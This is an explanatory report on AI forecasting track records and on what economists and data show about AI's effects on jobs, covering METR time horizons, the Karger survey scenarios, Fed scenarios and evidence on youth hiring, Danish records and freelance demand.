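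Several prominent recent forecasts expected AI to advance faster than it did. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 predictions, five of which had been settled by September. Only one of the five came true, the prediction that AI would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. The four failures were Geoffrey Hinton's forecast that AI would make radiologists obsolete, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Elon Musk's that it would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Sam Altman's that AI agents would join the workforce that year. The site picks the most prominent predictions, which are probably bolder than average.

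*AI 2027* has done better, though it also overestimated the pace of progress on most measures. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, found that progress on measurable predictions was about 65% as fast as in the scenario. They raised that estimate to about 75% in July, and the August update put it at 70–90%. At 65% of the scenario's pace, the rise from automated coding to superintelligence would run from late 2027 to mid-2029.

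These averages combine very different results. The story had the leading AI company earning $38 billion a year in September 2026, when Anthropic was earning about $65 billion. But the story's AI was far more capable at real work than today's. According to Naam, the tasks it could complete with 80% success were more than 110 times as long as those OpenAI and Google found their own AI could complete. AI's contribution to research was also far behind the story in August, compared with the other measures, but in November the group estimated that it was five months ahead of the story. This is the story's most important variable, and such a large reversal reflects how poorly people can measure it as much as how fast it grew.

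### What the errors have in common

Forecasters have most often underestimated how quickly AI's scores would rise on tests with checkable answers. Many of the forecasts that proved too fast were about AI taking over people's work. Hinton, Amodei and Altman all expected AI to do all or most of a job, whereas the Olympiad forecast that came true was about a test. AI's success hasn't been limited to tests, since firms have bought much more AI than forecasters predicted, but they haven't yet replaced people with it as the boldest predictions said they would.

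Todd notes that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by now, and they were right. So someone could have badly underestimated AI's abilities and still forecast its short-term effect on jobs accurately. That may not last, because a forecaster who is wrong about AI's abilities for long enough will eventually be wrong about their effects too.

Cotra's more recent forecasts were first too low and then too high, all within a year. In January she forecast a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of 2026. After Claude Opus 4.6 reached about 12 hours and solved 14 of METR's 19 longest software tasks at least once, she dropped that forecast and guessed that the year would end above 100 hours. In November, Kinniment and colleagues reported a time horizon of up to 27 hours.

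Her original forecast, which seemed out of date within two months, now looks better than its replacement. The comparison isn't quite fair, because METR had switched to harder tasks and AI companies have stronger models that they haven't released. Still, she had warned in March that the Opus 4.6 figure was very noisy, and then changed her forecast more than fourfold largely because of it. Forecasters who moved their dates earlier in November after one assessment of one company may have made the same mistake.

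In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Ryan Greenblatt (2025) of Redwood Research recalled that there had been fairly good arguments for an eight-hour time horizon by August 2025. GPT-5 had a time horizon of a little over two hours. But for 2026, he expected a much smaller speedup from AI than METR's findings suggest.

### Incentives and selection

Many of the people who predict early dates benefit from doing so. Hassabis and Amodei run companies that need investors and staff to believe in the technology. Yet ignoring company leaders altogether would have been a worse mistake than believing them. Todd found them only a little too optimistic, and he suggests that what they promise in six months usually takes six to 18. Applying the same factor to Hassabis's latest estimate would put AGI between late 2028 and late 2035, although this stretches a rule based on much shorter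 forecasts.

The AI Futures Project has a different reason to favor early dates, which is that they strengthen its case for slowing AI development. The group called for an urgent pause or slowdown in the same post as its November forecast. Its record still gives some reason to trust it. In 2025 it published later dates even though they weakened its case, and it has publicly graded its own predictions.

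Selection bias is harder to correct for, because people who think superhuman AI is close are more likely to spend years forecasting it than people who think it's a century away. Researchers at AI conferences are a broader group, but they are experts in building AI and have little practice in forecasting. Superforecasters have that practice, but most know less about AI.

The forecasters with early dates also influence one another. Kokotajlo partly deferred to Lifland and Greenblatt when he estimated how fast AI's help to programmers was growing. Cotra thanked all three for comments on her November article. She also works at METR, which produced the assessment that she, the AI Futures Project and Mowshowitz were all responding to. Their agreement that 2027 is possible should therefore count for much less than the same agreement among people who had formed their views independently.

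None of these forecasters has a track record on SAR or TED-AI, because neither has arrived. Sarma and colleagues conclude that the field has too few settled forecasts to tell whose probabilities deserve trust, and that people in the same organisation often draw opposite conclusions from the same data. They advise governments to prepare for several possible dates and to decide in advance what would make them act. Their suggested triggers include an AI that completes, without help, software projects lasting several weeks, and the automation of more than half of AI research.

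## What do economists assume about AI progress, and what do they expect to follow from it?

Most economists expect AI to improve a great deal by 2030, though few think it will surpass people at nearly everything by then. Their main disagreement with forecasters such as Amodei is about the effects of AI progress. In one survey, economists forecast unemployment of only about 6% in 2030 even if machines outperformed people at most work by then.

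### Three versions of 2030

For *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026) surveyed five groups between October 2025 and February 2026: 69 economists, 27 people at AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public. The survey took eight hours on average and experts earned $100 an hour, so they probably thought harder than people do in an ordinary poll. But only about 3% of the 4,866 experts invited finished it, and only two of the 69 economists came from the group of famous names that included Nobel Prize winners.

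Respondents read descriptions of three levels of AI progress by the end of 2030:

- In the slow scenario, AI is a capable assistant. It can take on many well-defined jobs that last up to a day, but people still make nearly all scientific breakthroughs.
- In the moderate scenario, AI is more like a colleague. It can run projects that last several days, and robots can unload the dishwasher in any American home.
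- In the rapid scenario, AI can surpass the best human minds. No freelance programmer, paralegal or bookkeeper can outperform it, and it can run a film studio as well as a highly competent chief executive. Robots do housework and plumbing faster and more reliably than most people.

The rapid scenario is about as demanding as TED-AI for office work and more demanding overall, because a TED-AI wouldn't need a body.

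An ability counts only if the AI is about as reliable as the people who do the work professionally and its computing costs no more than a professional in 2025 would have earned for the same time on the task. Such an ability counts even if nobody uses it. Karger and colleagues told respondents that laws, social norms or slow integration could keep firms from using abilities that AI already had.

Each respondent then estimated the probability that a panel of experts at the end of 2030 would pick each scenario as the closest match. On average, economists gave the slow scenario 38.6%, the moderate one 47.4% and the rapid one 14.0%. The AI experts (the industry and policy groups together) gave the two faster scenarios a combined 62%, almost the same as the economists' 61%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 12.6% and the public 18.1%.

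These answers may not be fully independent, because respondents first saw the average estimates of an expert panel from June 2025, which were 30% for slow progress, 48% for moderate and 22% for rapid. The economists' figure for the moderate scenario is almost identical to the panel's.

### What economists expect to happen

Respondents forecast the US economy twice. They gave an unconditional forecast, which reflected everything they believed about AI and the rest of the world, and conditional forecasts for each scenario. These are the economists' median answers:

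| | Recent level | 2030, unconditional | 2030, rapid | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Annual GDP growth | 2.4% | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
| Labour force participation | 62% | 61% | 59% | 58% | 55% |
| Unemployment | 4.2% | 5% | 6% | 5% | 6% |
| Labour's share of output | 55% | 54% | 52% | 50% | 45% |
| White-collar share of the labour force | 20% | 21% | 21% | 22% | 20% |
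| Working hours in which people use generative AI | 3% | 10% | 24% | 40% | 62% |

In the rapid scenario, economists expect the US labour force participation rate, the share of adults who have a job or are looking for one, to fall from 62% to 55% by 2050. The rate was last that low before women entered the workforce in large numbers.

Part of that fall is due to the population ageing. Economists expect participation of 59.2% in 2050 even if AI progress is slow, so Karger and colleagues estimate AI's contribution as the difference between the two scenarios, 4.2 percentage points. That is 60% of the seven-point fall, or about 11 million of 270 million adults. They round these figures down to "roughly half" and 10 million.

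This is a net figure and much narrower than labour displacement. A paralegal who loses a job to AI doesn't lower participation if they become a care worker or are still looking for work.

The figure of 55% also depends on a statistical correction. The economists who took part were less experienced and more often European than those invited, so Karger and colleagues gave more weight to the under-represented groups. Without that correction, the median for the rapid scenario in 2050 would be 58%. The correction nearly doubles the expected fall, from four points to seven, which is a large adjustment to base on a sample of about 60 people.

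The 6% unemployment rate understates the fall in employment in the rapid scenario, because the economists expect most of the people without work to leave the labour force, and the rate doesn't count them. In 2030, participation would be 2.2 percentage points lower than with slow progress and unemployment one point higher. At today's population, that means about 7 million fewer people in work. Unemployment of 10%, the bottom of Amodei's range, would mean roughly 10 million more unemployed people than now if nobody gave up looking. The economists' rapid scenario is therefore closer to the mild end of Amodei's warning than the two unemployment rates suggest.

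However, economists don't expect office workers to suffer most. In their forecasts for the rapid scenario, the white-collar share of the labour force stays at about a fifth, while the blue-collar share drops to 8% by 2050 and care and service work grows to 57%. AI experts expect the white-collar share to fall to 18%, and superforecasters expect it to fall to 16%. The survey's white-collar group covers business and analytical jobs, so it is much smaller than the cognitive group in Anthropic's model. When economists ranked occupations by expected growth up to 2030, they put clerks near the bottom, but their rankings overall were unrelated to a standard measure of AI exposure.

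### Why would such capable AI change so little?

The economists' most common explanation was that new technologies spread slowly. They pointed out that electricity, cars and personal computers all took decades to raise productivity measurably. Others expected shortages of energy and chips, trade wars or an ageing population to offset some of the gains.

Economists expect AI to spread slowly, even once it is very capable. In the rapid scenario, AI in 2030 can do almost any office job more cheaply than a person, but they forecast that people will use it in only 24% of working hours that year and 62% in 2050. If competition instead forces firms to adopt such AI within a few years, the effects on jobs should be much larger, even with the same capability timeline.

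Diffusion can't fully explain these forecasts, though. If robots could fix pipes and clean homes better than people, it is hard to see why care and service jobs would absorb so many workers by 2050. Perhaps economists expect customers to insist on human carers. They may also not have taken the scenario description literally. In their written explanations, respondents who departed from the scenarios usually assumed faster progress in office work and slower progress in robotics.

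Tom Cunningham, the METR economist, admits he had similar trouble. In *Taking AGI Literally*, Cunningham (2026) writes that after two years of work on the economics of AI, he had never really asked himself what the world would be like if computers could do everything people can. When he did, he concluded that it might happen and that "things would go bananas". His experience is not evidence of what 69 other economists were thinking, but the survey also displayed decades of steady historical data next to each question, and Karger and colleagues acknowledge that respondents may have stayed too close to it.

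The economists were much less certain than their medians suggest. Karger and colleagues pooled all the economists' probabilities for labour force participation in 2050 in the rapid scenario. The pooled 80% range is about 45% to 65%, and the chance that participation falls below 45% is roughly one in seven. A fall that large would take tens of millions of people out of the labour force. The Congressional Budget Office projects 62.2% for 2050, according to *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, the Forecasting Research Institute's public summary of the survey, so even the economists' unconditional forecast is well below the official one.

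### Do economists disagree about AI or about the economy?

Writing about AI and growth in 2025, Cunningham argued that "the disagreement is about the AI, not about the economics," a line that Karger and colleagues quote. In his view, forecasters differ mainly because they expect AI capabilities to improve at different rates, and much less because they disagree about adoption or how well machines can substitute for people.

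The published forecasts seem to bear him out. Cunningham (2025), in *Forecasts of AI & Economic Growth*, lists 14 of them with their assumptions. At the bottom is Acemoglu's, with 0.07 percentage points of extra growth a year. At the top are Korinek and Suh's scenario, with growth of 18% a year, and Epoch AI's GATE model, with 30%. Both of those assume that machines will eventually do everything. (Ege Erdil, GATE's lead author, doesn't personally expect 30% growth over the next ten years.)

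The forecasts near the bottom aren't independent of one another, either. IMF economists reused Acemoglu's three main numbers for their European forecast. Economists at the European Central Bank adapted his method, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model borrowed the assumption that firms will profitably automate only 23% of exposed tasks. If that assumption is too low for the AI of 2026, all of these forecasts are too low.

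Karger and colleagues tested Cunningham's claim and reached the opposite conclusion. They divided the variation in the economists' forecasts into four parts. The table shows each part's share for two of the forecasts.

| Source of variation | GDP growth, 2030 | Participation, 2050 |
|---|---|---|
| Each economist is unsure what would happen in a given scenario | 78.7% | 56.7% |
| Economists expect different results from the same scenario | 16.1% | 39.7% |
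| Each economist is unsure which scenario will happen | 4.9% | 3.5% |
| Economists give the scenarios different probabilities | 0.3% | 0.2% |

Most of the variation comes from each economist's own uncertainty. Only the second and fourth rows measure disagreement between economists. For participation in 2050, disagreement about what capable AI would do accounts for about 40% of the total variation, while disagreement about whether it will arrive accounts for almost none.

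This is strong evidence about these 69 people but weaker evidence about the wider dispute, partly because the measured importance of the timeline depends on how large an effect respondents expect AI to have. If one economist gives the rapid scenario a 5% chance and another gives it 50%, their overall forecasts differ by 1.8 points when both think it would lower participation by 4 points, and by 13.5 points when both think it would lower participation by 30. Economists mostly expect a small effect, so their disagreement about timelines makes little difference to their forecasts. Among people who expect a huge effect, the same disagreement would account for most of the difference in their forecasts.

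The calculation also puts some disagreement about AI progress in the wrong row, because Karger and colleagues combined the slow and moderate scenarios. Economists' views of progress differ most across these two scenarios. A quarter of economists gave the slow scenario less than a 17% chance, and another quarter gave it at least 60%. Separating the scenarios probably wouldn't reverse the result for growth in 2030, because their median forecasts are only 0.6 percentage points apart.

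The 2050 figures have a more serious problem, because the scenarios describe AI in 2030 and leave the following twenty years open. One economist might assume that AI stops improving in 2031, and another that it becomes superhuman at everything by 2035. The calculation would count the resulting difference in their forecasts as a disagreement about economics. This may partly explain why disagreement within scenarios accounts for 40% of the variation in participation forecasts for 2050 but only 12% for 2030.

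Cunningham also explains a different gap from the one Karger and colleagues explain. Cunningham compares published forecasts, some of which assume full automation and some of which assume tools like those of 2023, so capability unsurprisingly explains much of the difference. Karger and colleagues asked everyone to assume the same AI capabilities and found that the economists still disagreed, and that most of them still expected moderate effects. Economists therefore probably wouldn't adopt Amodei's forecast just because they accepted his timeline. They would also have to change their minds about how quickly firms adopt AI and what displaced workers do next.

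### How much of the 2030 scenarios had come true by December 2026?

Four years before the deadline, AI had reached or passed some parts of the slow scenario but not others. The table covers four of the abilities the scenarios describe, using the survey's conditions on cost and reliability.

| Ability | Slow | Moderate | Rapid | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Freelance software jobs | About half of the jobs that take a person a day | Almost all jobs that take up to five days | No freelancer outperforms AI | Slow probably met; moderate not met |
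| Research | Literature reviews like a capable PhD student's, but few original solutions | Autonomous laboratories make rapid advances in fields such as solar cells | Research that took years takes months or less and yields game-changing technologies | Past slow in mathematics; moderate not shown |
| Writing | Respectable short stories | Novels that a mainstream publisher would accept with normal editing | A novel good enough for a Pulitzer Prize | Slow probably met; moderate not shown |
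| Household robots | Load and unload a dishwasher in some homes, slowly and with occasional help | Do this in any US home as fast as most people | Work in any home in the world and fix the plumbing | Slow not shown |

**Freelance software jobs.** On METR's success curve, the best public models of November 2026 complete about 74% of eight-hour tasks, more than the half that the slow scenario requires. METR's tasks are a reasonable stand-in for freelance jobs because the people METR timed were new to each project, as freelancers usually are, and worked from clear instructions. Cost is also unlikely to be an obstacle, since Claude Fable 5's budget for freelance projects was well below the value of the freelancers' work.

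The same curve puts the success rate on five-day tasks (40 working hours) at about 42%, far below "almost all". Real clients may be harder to satisfy than METR's automated grading. In July, the best AI passed only 16% of complete freelance projects, but most weren't software jobs, so the result is weak evidence about this ability.

**Research.** In the slow scenario, AI rarely finds new and workable solutions to difficult problems. That stopped being true in mathematics in September, when OpenAI's agents solved the Navier–Stokes problem. The cost condition is hard to apply to this result because nobody knows how many years of a mathematician's salary the same proof would have cost.

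In the moderate scenario, AI runs physical laboratories and steadily improves things like fusion reactor components. Success in mathematics can't show that AI has reached this level, because proofs don't require a laboratory. The work on AI's own development is closer, because Claude Opus 5.5 chose experiments more efficiently than human experts did. But those experiments ran on a single chip and involved no materials or equipment that could break.

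The evidence on more routine research is mixed. Molly Kinder's comparison of Claude with her student researchers suggests that AI has reached the slow scenario's standard for literature reviews. But in Epoch AI's tests on its own work, the leading models still failed about a third of the criteria for employees. A literature review that invents a finding or misses the main objection to one is less reliable than a good PhD student's.

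**Writing** is the hardest ability to check, because the main tests of AI at paid work cover reports and presentations rather than fiction. Karger and colleagues' questionnaire cites an analysis of studies up to January 2025 that found no significant difference between the creative ideas of AI models and those of people, so respectable short stories are a modest requirement for the models of late 2026. But a 100,000-word novel with a coherent plot and consistent characters is much harder to produce than a good idea for a story. To settle whether AI meets the moderate standard, publishers or readers would have to judge whole books without knowing who wrote them.

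**Household robots.** Evaluators tested GPT-6 Astra on controlling a single robot arm, which is much less than the slow scenario requires. A robot filmed emptying one familiar dishwasher might come close if it also worked reliably in other people's kitchens. The cost condition is easier to meet than it looks because it covers only computing, so the robot itself could be very expensive. A household deciding whether to keep its cleaner would also consider the robot's price.

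### What the advances of 2026 do to the probabilities

The economists answered before most of this happened. One quiz question in the survey asked about the length of software tasks that AI could complete more than half the time, and the correct answer was "a few hours". Nine months after the survey closed, METR reported a time horizon of 27 hours.

For software, the slow scenario would now require progress to almost stop for four years. If "almost all" five-day jobs means 95% of them, then on METR's curve AI would need a time horizon of about 1,220 hours, 5.5 doublings from 27 hours. It would get there in mid-2028 if the time horizon kept doubling every 3.6 months, and in early 2030 if the doubling time returned to its earlier seven months. Both dates are before the survey's deadline. METR's tasks are tidier than some real jobs, so the true dates are probably later, but the faster pace leaves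 some room for delay.

A 38.6% probability of slow progress therefore looks much too high for software and mathematics, though it is easier to defend for the scenario as a whole, which includes robots. By 2030, AI might match the rapid scenario in programming, the moderate one in writing and only the slow one in housework. Nobody can say which scenario a panel would choose in that case, because the survey leaves panelists to decide how much each ability matters. This vagueness is a drawback for forecasts of office jobs, because AI could replace an insurance clerk without being able to do housework.

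Some experts had already changed their minds before the survey ended. In February 2026, members of the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel gave the rapid scenario higher probabilities than Karger and colleagues' respondents did, but the two groups' economic forecasts were nearly the same.

If economists raised the probability they assign to rapid AI progress from 14% to 50%, with everything else unchanged, their forecast for labor force participation in 2050 would fall from 58.3% to about 56.9%. This figure is approximate because it treats medians as averages. Raising the probability to 100% would lower the forecast only to 55%. An outdated timeline for AI capabilities therefore makes their unconditional forecast understate job losses by a few million. It would understate them by tens of millions only if the economists were wrong about how rapid progress affects employment.

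### Positions since the survey

Oxford Economics' *Dystopian AI scenarios rely on dubious labour assumptions* (March 2026) calls mass unemployment improbable. The forecasting firm argues that it would happen only if AI brought huge productivity gains and also mainly replaced workers instead of helping them. The firm cites plentiful evidence that AI is making workers better at their jobs, and a long history of technologies creating new work. It concedes that AI might be better at automating jobs than earlier technologies were.

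The requirement of huge productivity gains is doubtful, because Anthropic's model predicts large job losses even when AI is only slightly cheaper than the people it replaces. The other requirement, that AI mainly replaces workers, is much more important, but evidence from early 2026 may be a poor guide to whether it will be met. AI has to work alongside a person if it makes mistakes every hour, but not if it can work alone for days, and that ability has grown fastest since then.

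Oxford Economics also expects that if AI lowered inflation and left many people without work, governments and central banks would probably respond by spending more and cutting interest rates. So far, however, AI has pushed prices up. *Fed Chairman Warsh grapples with AI’s potential economic impact* (Rugaber, 2026) reports that several policymakers at the Federal Reserve, the US central bank, said in November that building data centres was adding to inflation, and that many signalled support for higher interest rates. The Fed could still cut rates if unemployment jumped. But lower rates help most when customers are spending too little, and they would do less for a bookkeeper whose employer is busy but no longer needs bookkeepers.

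In July 2026, more than 200 economists and AI researchers, including 16 Nobel Prize winners, took a more worried position. They signed a four-sentence statement organised by Stanford University's digital economy lab, according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026). The statement says AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years" and could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, in far less time. It names large-scale job displacement among the risks.

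This statement is more cautious than the fastest forecasts. It says only that AI "may" become so powerful within ten years of July 2026, a period that ends more than five years after Amodei's latest range. It includes no date or number for job losses. An economist who thought rapid progress by 2030 had a 14% chance could still sign it, since a small chance of an upheaval on that scale is a good reason to prepare. Some signatories work for Anthropic, Google or OpenAI, so it isn't purely a statement by economists.

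Even so, the wording is far more dramatic than Acemoglu's forecast. It shows that many prominent economists take the possibility of radically better AI seriously, which readers might not guess from the low published forecasts.

*The Federal Reserve's scenarios.* On November 16, Fed chair Kevin Warsh described three possible outcomes that the bank's staff had begun to study. EconoTimes' *Fed chair says super intelligence could reshape growth and jobs* (2026) summarises them:

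- AI raises productivity and both workers and owners of capital benefit. Growth stays above its long-run average, with nearly full employment.
- Growth is just as strong, but AI replaces some workers, who have difficulty finding other jobs. Unemployment rises above the level that counts as full employment.
- AI disappoints investors after years of heavy spending. Share prices fall, the economy slows and unemployment rises more.

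An executive order requires federal agencies to use the term "super intelligence" for all AI, so Warsh's references to it don't mean that the Fed expects superhuman AI. Inquisitr's *Fed Chair Kevin Warsh maps 3 AI scenarios, including job losses* (2026) reports that he called the scenarios illustrative rather than forecasts, and said that the most accurate outcome might be none of the three. The press accounts give no dates or level of capability for any of the scenarios, so the Fed's timeline, unlike the survey's, can't be tested.

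Warsh thinks AI could differ from electricity or the combustion engine, which led to decades of further ideas, because AI might produce ideas itself. AI forecasters make a similar argument about AI research, but Warsh applied it to growth and didn't estimate the size of the effect. He set up a task force to study the question. According to the Federal Reserve's *Productivity and Jobs* (2026), its leaders are the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, the Microsoft executive Asha Sharma and the Stanford economist Charles Jones, who is on leave at Anthropic. All three know the technology well and have ties to companies that benefit from high expectations of it.

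The disappointing scenario is the most unusual of the three because it brings the larger rise in unemployment without any advance in AI. Data-centre builders, chip salespeople and shop staff could lose their jobs when investment stopped, even though AI was doing no more work than before. These losses would not be labour displacement, but they would look much the same in the monthly unemployment rate. *Productivity and Employment*, from the economics blog Money and Banking, built its own three paths for the Fed on Karger and colleagues' scenarios and concluded that the evidence to tell the paths apart is still years away.

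## Have job losses followed AI capability so far, and what slows them?

AI improved enormously between 2022 and 2026, with almost no visible effect on total employment in rich countries. The clearest evidence that AI is replacing workers is that employers now hire Americans in their early twenties less often for jobs that AI can do or help with. Economists disagree about how much of that decline AI has caused.

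### The national figures

US unemployment fell to 4.03% in November 2026, the lowest rate since January 2025, even though employers cut 6,000 jobs that month. Berger (2026), in *BLS Jobs Report Recap (November)*, explains that the number of people available for work is now growing very slowly, so unemployment can fall even when employers add few jobs. Over the previous six months, employers added an average of 58,000 jobs a month, and unemployment fell by 0.27 percentage points.

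The unemployment rate can therefore hide a lot of displacement. If AI eliminated 50,000 jobs a month while the rest of the economy added 108,000, total employment would still rise by 58,000 a month. Few people would notice the loss of 600,000 jobs a year if the workers who lost them found new ones.

Employment by industry is slightly more informative. In *Six Takeaways from the November Jobs Report*, Baker (2026) calls the impact of AI "largely invisible". Professional, scientific and technical services, which include law, accounting and consulting, employed 1.0% more people than a year earlier. Insurance employed 2.6% fewer, a loss of 77,200 jobs, and Baker considers it the one major sector where large losses to AI are plausible. Film lost 4.9% of its jobs and publishing 1.6%, but mergers have also cut jobs in both.

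Unemployment among college graduates was only 2.4%, but a law graduate who works in a café counts as employed. *AI Is Changing Who Gets Hired Before It Changes How People Work* (Rike and Buchanan, 2026) cites a Federal Reserve Bank of New York finding that in September, 42.5% of graduates aged 22 to 27 were in jobs that don't usually require a degree, the highest share since 2020.

### Fewer young people in exposed jobs

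The best-known evidence of displacement comes from payroll data. *Canaries in the Coal Mine* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) used records from the payroll company ADP to follow between 3.5 and 5 million full-time employees from January 2021 to June 2026. It ranked occupations by exposure to AI and divided them into five groups.

Among workers aged 22 to 25, employment in the two groups of jobs most exposed to AI fell by about 11% after ChatGPT came out in November 2022, while employment in the other three groups grew by about 10%. Employment in the exposed jobs was therefore about 19% lower than if it had kept pace with the other groups (0.89 / 1.10 = 0.81).

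The first version of the study, in August 2025, reported a 13% relative decline, using a statistical model that adjusted for shocks to individual firms. The 19% figure uses a newer, simpler measure, so comparing the two overstates the change. On the newer measure, the gap was 15% in July 2025, and it has since widened by about four percentage points a year. At that pace, it would reach 50% in about 2033, two years after the end of Amodei's latest forecast range for the loss of half of entry-level office jobs.

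The decline comes from reduced hiring. Young people in exposed jobs have become less likely to leave or lose them since 2022. A call centre can take on eight trainees a year instead of ten without laying anyone off, so counts of layoffs would miss this kind of displacement.

Experienced workers show no comparable gap. Employment of people aged 35 to 49 in the most exposed jobs grew by about 10%, and total employment at the firms in the sample grew by 6%. People aged 22 to 25 make up less than a tenth of the sample, and 57% of them worked in the more exposed jobs in 2022. Even if AI caused the whole 19% shortfall, the missing jobs would equal at most about 1.2% of the sample's jobs.

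The pattern is at least what one would expect if AI were responsible. Using data on how people use Claude, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that young people's employment fell most in occupations where AI tends to do tasks by itself, and did not fall where people mainly use AI as an assistant. The link between automation and falling employment also weakens steadily with workers' age.

### Did AI cause the decline?

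Education is the most difficult rival explanation to rule out. Exposed jobs employ many more graduates, and the pandemic disrupted the schooling of people now in their early twenties. Without adjustment, young people's employment in the most exposed fifth of occupations fell by 18 percentage points relative to the least exposed fifth. Adjusting for the share of graduates in each occupation halves that decline to 9 points. In a second sample, of firms observed since 2021, the same adjustment reduces the decline from 19 points to 6, and the remaining 6 points could be due to chance.

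This adjustment may remove some of AI's effect, because AI is especially good at knowledge people learn from textbooks. The estimates with and without the adjustment are best read as a range.

Part of the decline also reverses a boom. Early in the pandemic, young people's employment in the most exposed jobs rose by 13 points relative to the least exposed, and it has since fallen by about 30. The first 13 points of that fall returned it to its pre-pandemic level by November 2022. The decline then continued for more than three years, whereas a simple correction should have stopped at that level.

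Remote work is another possible cause, perhaps because beginners are harder to train from a distance. Economists at the payments company Stripe, cited by Rike and Buchanan, find that it explains 56–88% of the recent drop in young graduates' full-time employment, and that AI exposure has no significant effect. But when Brynjolfsson and colleagues adjusted for remote work, their estimate fell only from 18 points to 15. They also found a decline in exposed jobs that are hard to do from home, such as bank teller and receptionist. The two teams used different data, and it isn't clear whose is better.

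A bigger worry is that the decline looks much smaller in a national survey. For the youngest workers, the American Community Survey shows a gap of 2.2 percentage points between the most and least exposed jobs from 2022 to 2024, which is within the margin of error. The comparable gap in ADP's payroll data is 13.2 points. ADP's clients are larger than average and employ more people in exposed occupations, so its data may exaggerate the national decline.

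AI has probably reduced hiring of young people in some occupations, given how closely the losses follow automation and how long they have lasted. AI's share of the 19% is unknown and may well be less than half. Researchers disagree much less about everyone else. Gimbel and colleagues (2025), whom Brynjolfsson and colleagues cite, also found no widespread fall in employment in exposed jobs.

### Two years of Danish records

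Denmark has better data on individual workers, though for an earlier period. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) links a survey of 25,000 people in 11 highly exposed occupations about their use of AI chatbots to monthly government records of their pay and hours through December 2024. It compares how outcomes changed for people who adopted chatbots with how they changed for people who didn't (a difference-in-differences design), so permanent differences between the two groups, such as adopters having always earned more, cancel out.

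Humlum and Vestergaard found no effect of chatbots on earnings or hours, for individual workers or for whole workplaces, and could rule out effects larger than 2%. The first version of their paper, Humlum and Vestergaard (2025), had ruled out effects above 1% and estimated that chatbots saved users 3% of their time, or a little over an hour in a 37-hour week. An employer can't eliminate a worker's job to save one hour a week, and the worker can easily find something else to do with the time.

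Work did change in other ways. Employers gave staff new tasks, such as overseeing AI and connecting it to other systems, and some workers who adopted AI moved into better-paid occupations. So AI may have to change how work is organised for some time before it affects anyone's hours.

Like the American results, these show little effect on the average worker. But the records stop a few months before the best model's time horizon reached one hour, and by November 2026 it was 27 hours. The Danish study is therefore good evidence that the chatbots of 2023 and 2024 displaced very few people, but weak evidence about agents that can work by themselves for a day.

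### What employers report

Yotzov, Barrero and colleagues (2026) surveyed nearly 6,000 executives in the United States, Britain, Germany and Australia for *Firm Data on AI*. The survey ran from November 2025 to January 2026, according to NBER's *Global Evidence on Business Use of AI*. Nine in ten executives said that AI had not affected employment or productivity at their firms over the previous three years.

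The executives expected AI to raise productivity by 1.4%, raise output by 0.8% and cut employment by 0.7% over the next three years. About half of the productivity gain would therefore go into producing more and half into employing fewer people. In a US workforce of 160 million, a 0.7% cut would be about 1.1 million jobs. Employees, by contrast, expected AI to raise employment at their firms by 0.5%.

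A revised version of the study in October 2026 still found almost no net effect on employment (Orrell 2026, *THE DAILY SCRAPE*). But executives now expected AI to add 0.6 percentage points a year to productivity growth, or about 1.8% over three years. More than 40% of firms expected either gains or losses in employment, so the average can be near zero even if many jobs move between firms.

Managers have overestimated AI's effect on jobs before. Around last December, 32% of respondents to a McKinsey survey expected AI to shrink their workforce within twelve months. In the 2026 survey, only 14% said it had. Now 39% expect cuts in the coming year. If they are overestimating by the same proportion, about 17% of firms will make cuts.

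### Layoffs that companies blame on AI

Goldman Sachs counted 208,000 layoffs that companies attributed to AI between May 2023 and October 2026, according to Fortune's *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (2026). That is about 5,000 a month, and the total is 0.13% of the US workforce. Goldman also estimates that data centre construction employs 319,000 more people than if the earlier trend had continued, so AI may so far have created more construction jobs than companies say they have cut because of it.

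Companies' explanations for job cuts can overstate or understate AI's role. An employer that hired too many people can impress investors by blaming AI for layoffs, a practice known as AI washing. Another may replace staff with AI and call it restructuring to avoid bad publicity. The outplacement firm Challenger, Gray & Christmas counted 121,401 cuts attributed to AI in the first ten months of 2026, 2.2 times as many as in all of 2025. But October had only 1,265, the lowest monthly total of the year. AI's abilities didn't decline that month, so the count must depend heavily on a few large announcements and on what companies choose to say.

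Workers report far more losses. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) reports a poll of 1,250 employed US adults in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI between 2023 and 2026. In a workforce of 160 million, that would be 4.8 million people, 23 times Goldman's count. Some respondents may have blamed AI for a dismissal that had other causes, but the poll also leaves out anyone who lost a job to AI and was still unemployed. In the same poll, 6% said they had moved into roles that AI created. The true number of losses probably lies between Goldman's and the poll's, but that range is too wide to be very useful.

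### Freelancers are more vulnerable

Displacement by AI should appear early in freelance work, because a client who no longer needs a freelancer stops posting projects. UCLA researchers followed 49,610 freelancers on Upwork from January 2021 to March 2026 and found that demand fell by about 7% in the kinds of work most exposed to AI, according to SmarterArticles' *Your Expertise Is Now a Commodity* (2026).

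The freelancers' qualifications also became less valuable. After ChatGPT's release, education, past jobs and client ratings became 7.8% less useful for predicting whom clients would hire, while the hourly rate became more useful. Demand moved towards cheaper freelancers. An experienced copywriter may therefore still find work but be less able to charge extra for experience.

Simple jobs have declined most. According to Huxiu's *AI冲击自由职业小额合同* (2026), a Chinese business report, Upwork's managers told investors in early 2026 that AI was hurting contracts worth $500 or less. In the first half of the year, entry-level projects fell by 29.3%, compared with 19.1% for the market as a whole. The wider fall suggests that Upwork has other problems besides AI, so the difference between the two figures is better evidence of AI's effect than either figure alone.

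This decline began while AI was still failing nearly all the complete freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index. A client who needs a few product descriptions doesn't need an AI that can produce an animated advertisement. Forecasts based on tests of complete projects can therefore put the start of displacement too late, even if they are right about when it will be widespread.

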